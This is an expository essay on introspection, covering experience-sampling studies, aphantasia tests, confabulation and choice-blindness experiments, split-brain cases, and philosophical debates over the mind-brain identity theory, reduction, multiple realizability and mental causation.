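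In a study published in 2008, Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt sampled the inner experience of 30 students at an American university. The students reported seeing something in the mind's eye in 34% of the sampled moments and inner speech in 26%. In 22% they reported what Hurlburt calls unsymbolized thinking, a definite thought without words, images or any other symbols. A moment could contain more than one of these. According to Hurlburt and Akhter's *Unsymbolized thinking* (2008), eight of the 30 students never reported an unsymbolized thought, while one reported them in 80% of samples.

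Hurlburt and Akhter describe a woman they call Evelyn, who was watching a commercial for an internet provider when the beeper sounded. She was wondering whether the provider was cheaper than her cable service. Asked whether she had thought this in words or pictures, she said she was "just thinking about it". She stated the thought four times, in different words each time but with the same meaning. People describing inner speech, by contrast, soon become confident of the exact words and repeat them consistently. This difference is useful evidence because it does not depend on Evelyn's opinion about what kind of thought she had, but it would also arise if she had thought in words and remembered only the topic.

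The philosopher Peter Carruthers doubts that such people observe a conscious thought. One woman, Diane, was looking at a box of breakfast cereal when her beeper sounded. She reported wondering, without words, whether to buy it, and thinking that she seldom ate breakfast and might waste it. Carruthers points out that anyone who knew these facts would have guessed as much, and suggests that Diane quickly did so herself and mistook the guess for an observation. Hurlburt and Akhter reply that many volunteers begin by believing that thought without words is impossible, and that someone guessing would choose a less embarrassing answer, such as inner speech.

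The reply is somewhat persuasive, but the interviews also train the volunteers in a way. Volunteers often report inner speech at first and withdraw that report after further questioning. Hurlburt thinks this shows they are getting better at observing, though a critic could say they are learning what the interviewer finds credible. Hurlburt and Akhter concede that an interviewer might lead a volunteer to report unsymbolized thinking, and they ask for studies by investigators unconnected with them.

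### Can people be wrong about what they are experiencing now?

Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that people make large mistakes even about their present experience, including when they are calm and attentive. If people look straight ahead and slowly bring a playing card in from the side, they cannot identify it until it is almost in front of them, yet many believe that they see a wide area clearly at any one moment. People who picture their own house also find it surprisingly hard to say whether the whole front is there at once, or whether the edges are coloured or merely not grey, though the image is supposedly before them as they answer.

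The card shows only that people pick up little detail away from the centre of their vision. We can conclude that they are wrong about their experience only if we assume that it contains no more detail than they can use. The questions about the house are more troubling, because the difficulty remains no matter how long people look.

Better methods have not ended the conflicts between laboratories either. Alan Moore and Schwitzgebel found that people reading a text reported speaking it inwardly about 59% of the time. Hurlburt and his colleagues (2018) used the beeper and found a rate of about 3%. Unless the readers in the two studies were very different, at least one method is badly wrong about a familiar experience.

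### Physical checks on reported images

Watson thought nobody could test imagery objectively, but researchers now have at least two tests for visual imagery. One uses binocular rivalry. If a person's left eye sees a green pattern and her right eye a red one, she usually sees one or the other rather than a mixture. Most people are more likely to see the red pattern if they have just imagined it. In 2018 Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson tested 15 people with aphantasia, who report having no visual imagery. Trying to imagine a pattern had almost no effect on which one they saw.

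The other test measures the pupil, which narrows in bright light. In most people it also narrows a little when they imagine something bright. In 2022 Lachlan Kay and colleagues found no significant sign of this in 18 people with aphantasia, although their pupils reacted normally to bright shapes they actually saw. Their pupils also widened when they tried to imagine four shapes instead of one, as pupils do with mental effort, so they were probably trying to form the images.

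These results count against the suggestion that people with aphantasia have ordinary images but fail to notice them. They also make it more likely that some of the old disagreement came from real differences between people. But in a 2025 brain-scanning study, Shuai Chang and colleagues could tell from activity in the primary visual cortex which pattern a person with aphantasia was trying to imagine, about as well as they could for other people. In people with imagery, this activity resembled the activity that occurred when they saw the pattern, but in people with aphantasia it did not. Their visual system therefore represents the pattern, but the representation may not be an image in Titchener's sense.

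This evidence would not have forced Titchener to concede, because all three studies concern visual images, and he accepted that silent words and muscular feelings could also carry a thought. To test the Würzburg claim fully, an experimenter would also have to rule out such words and feelings during a single thought like Külpe's about Hegel.

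## The reasons people give for their choices

Nobody could check what Külpe experienced when he thought of Hegel's objection, but the reasons people give for their choices are easier to check. An experimenter can influence a choice and then ask the chooser what influenced it. Social psychologists had been doing this for years, mostly for other purposes, when Nisbett and Wilson reviewed the results and added their own experiments in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In their view, people explain their choices much as an outsider would, by naming a cause that seems plausible.

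### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by, in what looked like a consumer survey, which of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When asked directly whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it. The position effect also appeared when 378 people compared four different nightgowns.

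In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name a detergent. Learning the pairs raised the average frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Almost all the students could still recall the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

People also named influences that had made no difference. Students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. For some of them, the researchers cut a description of the baby's messy crib. The cut had no detectable effect on how moving students found the passage, but 86% of those who read the description said it had added to the impact.

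Norman Maier had found both kinds of error in 1931. He asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach one while holding the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When someone got stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and the person usually found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had shown to be useless, and all of them said that the twirling had helped and the swinging cord had not.

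Nisbett and Wilson admitted choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong. But they were no better at predicting the real influences than the participants were at reporting them. They also acknowledged that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

### The outsider's guess

If people explain themselves by judging what is plausible, someone who was not there should give the same explanation. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this prediction by giving women a long file about an applicant for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. The files differed in whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident. The researchers also varied whether the women expected to meet her. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each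 of the five factors had influenced each rating. Other people, called observers, never saw a file and said how such facts would affect their opinion of someone.

The table gives the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

| Judgement | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable she was | 0.89 | −0.31 |
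| How sympathetic she would be | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| How intelligent she was | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The readers were right about what had influenced their judgements of intelligence, probably because everyone knows what is supposed to indicate intelligence. But the observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. For the other judgements, the readers' reports were nearly worthless, and the observers made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a correct report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. Researchers now apply versions of this test of privileged access to language models' explanations.

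A person may have introspected even if an observer gives the same answer, just as someone who reads a thermometer and a neighbour who guesses from the season may both say that it is ten degrees. The shared mistakes are better evidence against introspection, because readers who were consulting something private would probably have made different mistakes from people who had never seen the file.

### Causes and contents

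Nisbett and Wilson granted that a person knows what she is attending to and sensing, and knows her emotions, evaluations and plans better than an observer does. So a woman who says she prefers the right-hand stockings can be correct about her preference and wrong about its cause. Nisbett and Wilson's experiments showed only that whatever access people have to such causes is too poor to give accurate answers seconds or minutes later. They did not claim to have shown that people could never report causes accurately. Their view that even the accurate answers come from theories about plausible causes goes beyond the experimental evidence.

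They thought people overestimate their access to their own mental processes because they confuse a process with its intermediate results. An acquaintance, for example, said he knew exactly how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. But this didn't explain how he had remembered his uncle's surname.

Some of their evidence concerns mental contents as well as causes. In a study by Philip Zimbardo and colleagues, people who had been given a poor reason for accepting more electric shocks learned faster and had weaker skin responses than people given a good reason, which could mean that the shocks hurt them less. Yet they did not report significantly less pain. If the shocks did hurt them less, they were wrong about a present feeling and not just its cause. But learning speed and skin responses are indirect measures of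 pain, so the reports may have been right.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

The stocking study showed a pattern across a group, but not that any particular shopper's explanation was false. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) used a card trick to test individual explanations. The researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked for the person's reasons. Each person saw 15 pairs, and for three of those pairs the experimenter secretly handed over the photograph the person had rejected.

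How often people noticed depends on what counts as noticing. They gave some sign of it at the time in 46 of 354 swaps, or 13%. Even people who had unlimited time to choose between dissimilar faces noticed no more than 27% of the swaps as they happened. Afterwards, the researchers explained the trick and let anyone who then claimed to have noticed it pick out the swapped pictures. Including the swaps identified this way, the total was at most 26%, even counting those identified by people who also picked out pictures that had not been swapped. Before explaining the trick, the researchers had described such an experiment as hypothetical, and 84% of the people who had noticed nothing said they would notice a swap. This overconfidence resembles the bias blind spot, people's tendency to think themselves less biased than others.

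People explained the swapped choices as confidently and in as much detail as their real ones. Some gave reasons that fitted only the face they had rejected, such as dark hair when the woman they had chosen was blonde. These reasons cannot have produced the choice. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had actually chosen, such as a smile when the woman in the picture they were now holding looked solemn. Johansson and colleagues count these as truthful reports, though remembering the smile does not prove that it decided the choice.

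The effect extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) had people choose between two jams or two teas, then try their choice again and explain it. When the researchers secretly swapped the chosen sample for the rejected one, people noticed no more than a third of the time overall, and no more than half the time even when the jams tasted as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

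These experiments prove that ordinary people sometimes confabulate. Because people explained real and swapped choices so similarly, Johansson and colleagues also raised the possibility that confabulation is normal and that truthful reporting is what needs proof. But this similarity is no reason to think that most explanations are confabulated. The trick also gives people misleading evidence about what they chose, which they seldom face outside a laboratory. The similarity does show that a listener cannot use the speaker's confidence or the amount of detail to tell which explanations to believe.

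### The chicken claw and the snow shovel

In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a patient known as P.S. Surgeons had cut the main bundle of fibres between the halves of his brain to treat his epilepsy. In most people, the left hemisphere controls speech, and each hemisphere receives what the eyes see on the opposite side. The researchers flashed a chicken claw to P.S.'s left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right, then had him choose from a set of pictures. His right hand picked a chicken and his left hand picked a shovel. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

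The snow was the obvious reason for picking the shovel, but the hemisphere that controlled speech had not seen it. Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that makes up a coherent story about whatever the person does.

It is uncertain how much this case reveals about other people. P.S.'s speaking hemisphere lacked the information because surgeons had cut the connection, so the case does not show that an intact brain invents reasons when the real one is available. Few people have had the operation, and years of severe epilepsy may have altered their brains beforehand. Researchers also dispute how completely the operation divides the mind. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported that two split-brain patients could indicate whether something had appeared on either side, and roughly where, by speaking or using either hand. But the patients could not compare pictures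 on opposite sides. These results do not contradict the shovel story, but they make it less safe to assume that a patient's speech and left hand belong to two separate minds.

### What the experimenters hid

In a 1978 reply, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly could not report. Without a definition, a defender of the theory can reclassify any correct report as knowledge of content. They also objected to the design of the experiments. A student who read the *Rabbit, Run* passage with the messy crib never saw the version without it, yet to answer correctly she had to know how the two groups of readers differed. She might have known exactly what moved her without being able to work out that difference.

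Smith and Miller also said that the job-applicant study had used inappropriate statistical tests. They reanalysed it and found clear evidence that people had some access to their reasons. The original analysis correlated group averages across only five factors, which cannot show whether the readers who reported that a factor had influenced them strongly were the ones it had influenced most. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, added that the review of earlier research had been selective, and that participants' ideas about what the experimenter expected could explain the results.

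Ben Newell and David Shanks made a more specific objection to the stocking study in a 2014 review of unconscious influences on decisions. Suppose that a shopper examines the pairs from left to right and switches to each new pair unless it seems worse than the best so far. Because the pairs are identical, she will often end up with the last one. Position affected her choice only by setting the order in which she looked, so she is right to deny that she chose the stockings for their position. But if she explains her choice by saying that the pair on the right has a finer knit, she is still wrong about the stockings.

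### Thinking aloud

Nisbett and Wilson mostly asked people why they had done something. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people are much more reliable when they say what they are thinking as they work. Someone multiplying 17 by 6 might say "ten sixes, sixty; seven sixes, forty-two; a hundred and two". Ericsson and Simon thought people can report information while they are attending to it, because it is then in short-term memory. If a task takes only a few seconds, people can also report their thoughts accurately straight afterwards. After longer tasks, they forget steps and fill the gaps by inference.

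On this account, the effect of thinking aloud depends on what people are asked to do. Saying thoughts that are already in words changes little. Putting an image into words takes time but should not alter the course of thought. Explaining each step makes people think about things they would otherwise have ignored. A 2011 review of 94 studies by Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best supported this distinction. Thinking aloud had almost no average effect on performance, whereas explaining thoughts tended to improve it.

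This evidence also bears on Comte's claim that reasoning leaves no attention for observing it, because thinking aloud seems to interfere too little with tasks like these to make the reports useless. But it reveals only the steps that people attend to. The person who says "forty-two" does not report how her memory produced the number, and Ericsson and Simon did not expect her to. A shopper thinking aloud would probably not mention that she was favouring the stockings on the right, either.

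### When people do know

Two later studies found that people can know more about their choices than the earlier experiments suggested. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson’s findings?*, repeated the experiment with the swapped photographs, but had an expert interviewer guide people in describing some of their choices. By their count, people detected 80% of the swaps with this guidance, compared with 20.4% in the original procedure. Petitmengin and colleagues agree that people are usually unaware of how they decide, but think that people can become aware of it through specific mental acts.

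The improvement is large, but it is mainly in people's knowledge of which face they chose. Someone who has carefully described a choice will probably remember the face better and so notice when she gets the wrong one. She could still be mistaken about why she preferred the face she chose.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested people's knowledge of the reasons themselves, using choices much like Anna's. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of hypothetical rental homes. A table described each home by nine attributes, including size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, but not that they would have to report it.

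In the simplest model of such choices, a person gives each home a value

*V* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉

and takes the home with the higher value. Each *x* is the home's score on one attribute, and each *w* is the weight that the person gives to that attribute. People often simplify this. They may decide on one attribute alone, treat every attribute they care about as equally important, or count only which home is better on each attribute and ignore by how much. Morris and colleagues worked out from the 100 choices which method and weights best explained each person's decisions, then compared them with what the person reported. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone used the full calculation, but only 40% of these participants did.

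The average correlation between reported and calculated weights was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another. In a study of choices between real films, it was 0.57. About half of the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still high when these participants were excluded, at 0.75 and 0.82. People were worse at identifying their method. Between 35% and 47% described it correctly, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

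The researchers then ran the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had proposed. They showed new participants all of one chooser's decisions and paid them according to how accurately they worked out the chooser's weights and method. The choosers still did better, even though they weren't paid for accuracy. For homes, their reports explained twice as much of the variation in the weights as the observers' reports did, and for films, five times as much.

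These results surprised experts. Morris and colleagues described the home study to 147 decision scientists, whose average prediction for the correlation was 0.44. Only three predicted a figure as high as 0.80. The scientists were much better at predicting how many people would identify their own method.

The choosers' advantage may not come entirely from introspection. A woman who already knew she hated traffic could have worked out her weights from that. Morris and colleagues found little sign of this, since people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers who resembled the chooser demographically did no better than other observers. But they accept that this evidence is not conclusive, and suggest altering how people choose in a way that nobody could easily predict, then testing whether those people can report the change.

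Accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who rated themselves as more insightful were not reliably more accurate.

### What separates the accurate cases

Morris's participants had the relevant facts in a table in front of them, considered them deliberately and answered questions about those same facts. In the stocking study, the order of the goods influenced people's choices, though hardly anyone would treat order as a reason. This is probably the most important difference between the studies. People can often report a consideration they used, but they seldom notice an influence that affected how the options looked to them or which one came to mind. Morris's results give no reason to think Anna would know how much the sunshine had improved her impression of the fifth flat.

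Nisbett and Wilson explained the difference by plausibility. They predicted that people would report a cause accurately when it is easy to remember and plausible, and when few other causes seem plausible. This fits the intelligence ratings well, but it doesn't easily explain why Morris's choosers did better than observers who had the same general knowledge and saw every choice. Attention explains this better. If Anna pays unusually close attention to traffic, she can remember doing so, while an observer has to infer it. *In Search of Introspection* (MacCoun, 1983) had made the related suggestion that people may report causes accurately when they process information "mindfully".

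Nisbett and Wilson could reply that attention and intentions are contents, and that they had always said knowing these sometimes gives people an advantage over observers. That would make their theory compatible with Morris's results. But when people say they know why they chose a home, they often mean that they remember intending to choose the quieter one. If such an intention counts as content, the claim that people lack access to process covers much less of everyday self-explanation than it first seemed to.

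### Whether a mistaken reason is a mistake of introspection

The shoppers' explanations are a doubtful case of introspection, because introspection concerns only a person's own present or just-past mental states. A shopper could not establish just by attending to her thoughts that the order of the stockings influenced her choice, since that is a causal claim about the stockings as well as about her. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues on similar grounds that sceptics have misread the stocking study. According to the paper, they assume that introspection targets the causes of a mental process rather than the process itself, and they confuse introspecting with reasoning and remembering.

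This is right about the shopper's denial that position mattered, but her positive explanation could have come about in two ways. She may have chosen the last pair because it really did seem finer to her, in which case she reported her thinking correctly and was mistaken only about the stockings. Or she may have had no such thought and made it up when the interviewer asked, in which case she was wrong about her own recent thinking, which introspection is supposed to reveal. The stocking study fits both possibilities. Choice blindness is better evidence of the second kind of error, since a participant who cites the dark hair of a woman they rejected cannot be correctly reporting what attracted them to the blonde they chose. Even so, they may have relied on memory and guesswork without introspecting at all.

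Peter Carruthers thinks the sceptics' conclusion survives this defence. In *How we know our own minds* (2009), he argues that people learn about their own attitudes, such as beliefs and intentions, by interpreting themselves with the same capacity they use to interpret other people. He accepts that people can introspect what they perceive and imagine. On his theory, self-knowledge differs from knowledge of others only in drawing on some additional sensory evidence, such as inner speech and visual imagery (National Humanities Center, *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, 2011).

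One of Carruthers's arguments uses the case of Joe, another of Gazzaniga's patients. When the researchers flashed the word "walk" to Joe's right hemisphere, he got up and started to leave. Asked where he was going, he said he was going to get a Coke. Joe felt that he knew his intention directly, although he had made it up to fit what he was doing. According to the philosopher Uwe Peters, Carruthers infers that the same might be true of everyone, so feeling that we are introspecting an intention is no evidence that we are. Carruthers thinks we should give up the belief that we introspect our intentions unless other evidence supports it.

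Joe's case shows that the feeling can mislead, but not that it usually does. Carruthers can also explain the results of Morris's experiments, which may seem to provide the independent evidence he asks for. A participant who silently says "too much traffic" has evidence about her reasons that no observer has, and she could work out how she chose by interpreting her own inner speech. To refute him, researchers would need to find people who reliably know what they are thinking when they have no words, images or feelings to interpret. Hurlburt's volunteers say that this often happens to them, which is why Carruthers has reason to doubt their reports of unsymbolized thinking.

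## The claim that sensations are brain processes

Suppose one of Hurlburt's volunteers correctly reports a yellowish-orange patch in her mind's eye. According to the identity theory, defended by the philosophers U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart, she is reporting a process in her brain, even if she has never heard of neurons. Many philosophers of the 1950s followed Ryle in analysing mental words as descriptions of behaviour and dispositions to behave. In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), Place accepted this analysis for believing and wanting, but thought it failed for pains, after-images and pictures in the mind's eye. These seemed to be real inner events, and nearly everyone assumed that accepting them meant accepting dualism.

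### Identities that people discover

Place thought that "consciousness is a process in the brain" resembles the claim "his table is an old packing case." Unlike "a square is an equilateral rectangle," the claim about the table is not true by definition. Somebody has to look to find out whether it is true, but if it is, the table is the packing case and nothing else. We can say without contradiction that a man is in pain while nothing is happening in his skull, but this does not show that pain is not a brain process, just as being able to say that a man owns a table but no packing case does not show that tables are never packing cases.

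Introspection cannot reveal a nerve impulse. Place therefore compared consciousness to lightning, which is a motion of electric charges even though nobody can see the charges by looking at the flash. In Place's view, this identity holds because the moving charges explain why observers report a flash. Correlation alone would not be enough, since the tides are correlated with the phases of the moon and yet a record of the tides is not a record of the moon. By the same standard, consciousness is a brain process if processes in people's brains explain what they report when they introspect.

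This standard is too easy to meet. Epiphenomenalists believe that brain processes cause experiences, which cause nothing themselves. They can agree that the brain explains everything a person says about her experiences and still deny that the experiences are brain processes. In *Sensations and Brain Processes*, Smart (1959) thought that experiments could show that the relevant processes happen in the brain and not in the heart or liver, but that no experiment could decide between the identity theory and epiphenomenalism.

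Smart preferred the identity theory because it is simpler than dualism. "You cannot correlate something with itself," he wrote, so anyone who says that sensations are only correlated with brain processes is adding something to the world. A dualist also needs basic laws that connect sensations to arrangements of billions of neurons, whereas Smart expected any new basic law to concern simple things such as particles. He called these extra sensations "nomological danglers", the philosopher Herbert Feigl's term, because they would fall outside the laws of physics. He compared dualism to the naturalist Philip Gosse's claim that God created the earth about 4000 BC with the fossils already in the rocks. No evidence could refute that claim, but it leaves millions of facts unexplained.

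Simplicity is a reason to prefer one theory over another only if both account for all the facts, and a dualist will say that the identity theory leaves out how experiences feel. Smart called his preference largely "a confession of faith", and spent most of the paper arguing that no philosophical argument forces anyone to be a dualist.

### What a report of an after-image describes

The physiologist Charles Sherrington could trace how sunlight entering the eye leads to electrical disturbances in the cortex, but he could not see how science would explain the next step, when a person sees a bright disc in the sky, since nothing she sees would lead her to infer a brain. Place thought this puzzle came from what he called the phenomenological fallacy, the mistake of treating a description of how things look as a description of objects on a screen inside the mind. When a man reports a green after-image,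 there need be nothing green in front of him, and nothing in his brain is green either, so if his report describes a green object, that object has no place in physics.

Place denied that the report describes a green object. People first learn to call leaves green, and only later learn to say that something looks green, meaning that they are having the sort of experience that green things normally give them. A physiologist can therefore explain the report without finding anything green in the man's head. She has to find the sort of process that normally occurs when he looks at a green light, and explain how he learned to say "it looks green" when he doubts that anything green is there.

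Smart thought another objection, which he credited to the philosopher Max Black, was harder to answer. Before astronomers could discover that the Morning Star is the Evening Star, they needed two ways of picking out the planet. Likewise, before people can discover that a sensation is a brain process, they must pick out the sensation by some property, presumably how it feels. If that property is not physical, then property dualism is true, because even if the sensation and the brain process are a single event, that event has both physical and non-physical properties.

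Smart answered that people can pick out their experiences without mentioning any special property. He suggested that when a woman says she sees a yellowish-orange after-image, she means roughly that there is "something going on which is like what is going on when" she is awake with her eyes open and a real orange in front of her in good light. Smart called the quoted words topic-neutral because they leave open whether what is going on is physical. In the same way, she can truthfully say that someone is in the room when that person is a doctor, even if she has never heard of doctors.

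On this account, a person can learn through introspection that one of her states is like another, but not what either state is. This is why Aristotle could describe his aches correctly even though he believed that the brain cools the body. It also means that if she finds no neurons when she introspects, that is not evidence that she isn't observing their activity.

Smart's answer works only if people can notice that two things are alike without knowing how they are alike, and he was not sure they can. They probably can, since people often see that two brothers look alike without being able to say which features they share. But a dualist can reply that the after-image and the orange are obviously alike in how they look, and that Smart's paraphrase leaves this out. Smart (2006), answering the philosopher Galen Strawson, still insisted that an experience of red is not itself red and has no non-physical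 qualities.

### From introspection to dualism

A shorter argument for dualism also relies on introspection. The dualist argues that Anna knows her pain by introspection but knows no brain state that way, so her pain is not a brain state. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this is a fallacy, because what a person knows about a thing depends on how she thinks of it. Anna may know that her neighbour plays the piano without knowing that the mayor does, even if her neighbour is the mayor. A dualist can instead claim that brain states cannot be known by introspection. Paul Churchland replied that a materialist has no reason to accept this. If pains are brain states, people have been introspecting brain states all along, just as someone who feels the heat of a bath is sensing molecular energy.

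Smart also considered the objection that nobody can be wrong in sincerely reporting an after-image, although anyone can be wrong about a brain process. He replied that people have adopted a rule of normally accepting what the speaker says, because they have no other test. He expected the rule to last until the brain-process theory was much better developed and widely accepted. His theory therefore allows that a brain scan might one day show that someone is wrong about her own experience.

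Saul Kripke raised a more serious difficulty in 1970. Smart had granted that he could imagine turning to stone and still feeling pain, but pointed out that he could also imagine lightning not being an electrical discharge. Kripke argued that if lightning is an electrical discharge, it could not have been anything else. People who think they are imagining otherwise are imagining something that only looks like lightning. The same explanation does not work for pain, because anything that feels exactly like pain is pain. An identity theorist therefore needs another explanation of why pain without a brain seems possible. Smart's view of introspection suggests that if introspection does not reveal what pain is, it may not reveal what pain requires either.

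### Temperature and moving molecules

The Columbia philosopher Ernest Nagel worked out what it takes to reduce one science to another. In *The Structure of Science* (1961), he described a layman who can use a thermometer and then learns that the temperature of a gas is the mean kinetic energy of its molecules. The layman wonders what people mean when they say milk is at 10°C, since most of them know nothing about molecules. He may decide that only the molecules are real, or that the molecules are a useful fiction. Nagel thought such puzzles arise when people do not know how the reduction works.

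In simplified form, it works like this. Suppose *N* molecules, each of mass *m*, are flying about in a cubic box with sides of length *L*. A molecule moving towards one wall at speed *v* hits that wall once every 2*L*/*v* seconds, and its momentum changes by 2*mv* each time, so on average it pushes on the wall with a force of *mv*²/*L*. Adding up these forces, dividing by the area of the wall and allowing for motion in all three dimensions gives

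*pV* = ⅔*NE*

where *p* is the pressure, *V* is the volume and *E* is the mean kinetic energy of a molecule. Experimenters had already found that

*pV* = *NkT*

where *T* is the temperature above absolute zero and *k* is a constant. Nobody can derive this law from mechanics alone, because mechanics has no term for temperature. Nagel therefore added a premise that connects the two vocabularies, which philosophers call a bridge law:

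*T* = 2*E*/3*k*

The gas law now follows. In Nagel's model, scientists reduce a theory when they derive its laws from another theory in this way, using bridge laws where necessary.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, philosophers still disagree about whether bridge laws must state identities or whether correlations are enough. This matters for the mind because a dualist can accept a law that people feel pain whenever certain neurons fire, and can use it to derive facts about pain from facts about neurons. The derivation would satisfy the version of Nagel's model that requires only correlations, even if pain is not a physical process.

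The philosopher Paul Needham disputes even the gas example. He argues that the temperature of a gas does not reduce to average molecular energy once the reducing theory includes every condition the derivation needs. The equation holds only under certain conditions, such as thermal equilibrium. In *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?* (2010), Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann defend Nagel's model, arguing that its supposed difficulties either disappear on inspection or are substantive questions that do not refute it.

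Jaegwon Kim, a Korean-American philosopher, thought that bridge laws between mind and brain were the very thing that needed explaining. He proposed to replace them with definitions, in three steps:

1. Define the property by its causal role. A gene, for example, is whatever passes on inherited traits.
2. Find what plays that role. In living cells, it is DNA.
3. Explain how it does so, in this case by the way DNA copies itself and directs the making of proteins.

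After these steps, nobody needs an extra law linking genes to DNA. If pain is whatever state results from tissue damage and makes people wince and seek relief, neuroscientists could reduce it in the same way. Kim came to think this would work for beliefs and desires but not for how pain feels, because he did not think a causal role could define a feeling. In *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005), he accepted that this part of the mind resists reduction.

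### Pain in people and octopuses

Hilary Putnam objected in 1967 that the identity theory requires too much uniformity. If pain is one kind of brain state, then every creature that can feel pain must be capable of that state, including mammals, reptiles and octopuses. The same must hold for hunger and every other mental state. If a person and an octopus can both be hungry while in different physical states, hunger is not identical to either state. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* explains, the relation between mental and physical types would then be one to many, but identity requires it to be one to one. Putnam proposed instead that mental states are functional states, which creatures share if their inner states play the same role.

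Jerry Fodor extended the argument in 1974 to sciences such as economics. Gresham's law holds that bad money drives out good, but people have paid with strings of shells, banknotes and cheques, which have nothing interesting in common physically. A physicist could describe every payment but would have no reason to group them together. Fodor concluded that economics can have laws of its own even though each payment is a physical event. Many philosophers came to accept that each pain is a brain event while denying that pain in general is a kind of brain event.

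David Lewis and Kim replied by making the identities local. Human pain may be one kind of neural state and octopus pain another, just as temperature is molecular motion in a gas but something different in radiation crossing a vacuum. This reply preserves reduction but leaves unexplained what makes both states pain. If the answer is their causal role, that concedes most of Putnam's position. Other philosophers identify pain with a long "either-or" property that includes every physical state that can realise it. Kim doubted that such properties support a science. The word "jade", for example, covers two different minerals, and a geologist who tests only one learns nothing about the other.

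In 1999, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale questioned the evidence for multiple realisation. They noted that neuroscientists use the same names for brain areas in different species and learn about human brains by studying monkeys. They thought Putnam had described pain broadly and brain states narrowly, which makes a mismatch almost inevitable. This is a good reason not to assume multiple realisation among mammals, but it is less convincing for octopuses, whose nervous systems evolved separately and have many of their neurons in the arms. Fifty years after Smart published his claims, Polger defended similar ones in *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?*, while Hill (2019), in *Mind, identity theory of*, thinks the question remains open.

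### Whether a separate mental property can cause anything

Kim thought that people who believe in mental properties but reject both dualism and the identity theory face a dilemma. Suppose Anna touches a hot pan and pulls her hand away because it hurts. His causal exclusion argument runs as follows:

1. Anna's pain depends on a neural state but is a distinct property from it.
2. If a physical event has a cause, it has a sufficient physical cause. So something physical, presumably the neural state, is enough to make her hand move.
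3. An event does not have two distinct sufficient causes, except in cases like that of a man whom two gunmen happen to shoot at the same moment.
4. Pain and neurons are not like two gunmen who happen to fire together each time someone burns a hand.
5. So the neural state moves Anna's hand, and her pain does not.

Kim argued that pain could not cause other mental states either, such as a resolution to be more careful. The resolution depends on its own neural state, so the pain could cause it only by causing that neural state, which already has a physical cause. To keep mental causation, one must either identify the pain with something physical or deny the second premise.

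If pain causes nothing physical, Anna's pain does not cause her introspective report, "it hurts." She might still be right that she is in pain, but only because the neural state that makes her speak also produces the pain.

The third premise is the weakest. The two gunmen act independently, but Kim's opponents hold that the neural state guarantees the pain, so there is no coincidence to explain. Stephen Yablo described a pigeon trained to peck at anything red, which pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet is enough to make the pigeon peck, but its being red explains the peck better, since the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too. In the same way, pain may explain Anna's movement better than the exact pattern of firing does, if a slightly different pattern would also have hurt and made her move. Kim could say that this shows only which description is more informative,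 not which property causes the movement. The disagreement is then partly about what a cause is. Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, write that explanations at different levels typically complement one another, which fits Yablo's case.

### Yudkowsky on maps and levels

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, defended reductionism in a series of blog posts in 2008. In *Reductionism*, he points out that engineers model a Boeing 747 using wings and airflow, without representing quarks, because nobody could run a model of every particle. The plane itself has no separate ingredient called lift. Yudkowsky concludes that different levels, such as wings and quarks, belong to people's models, and that reality has only the most basic level.

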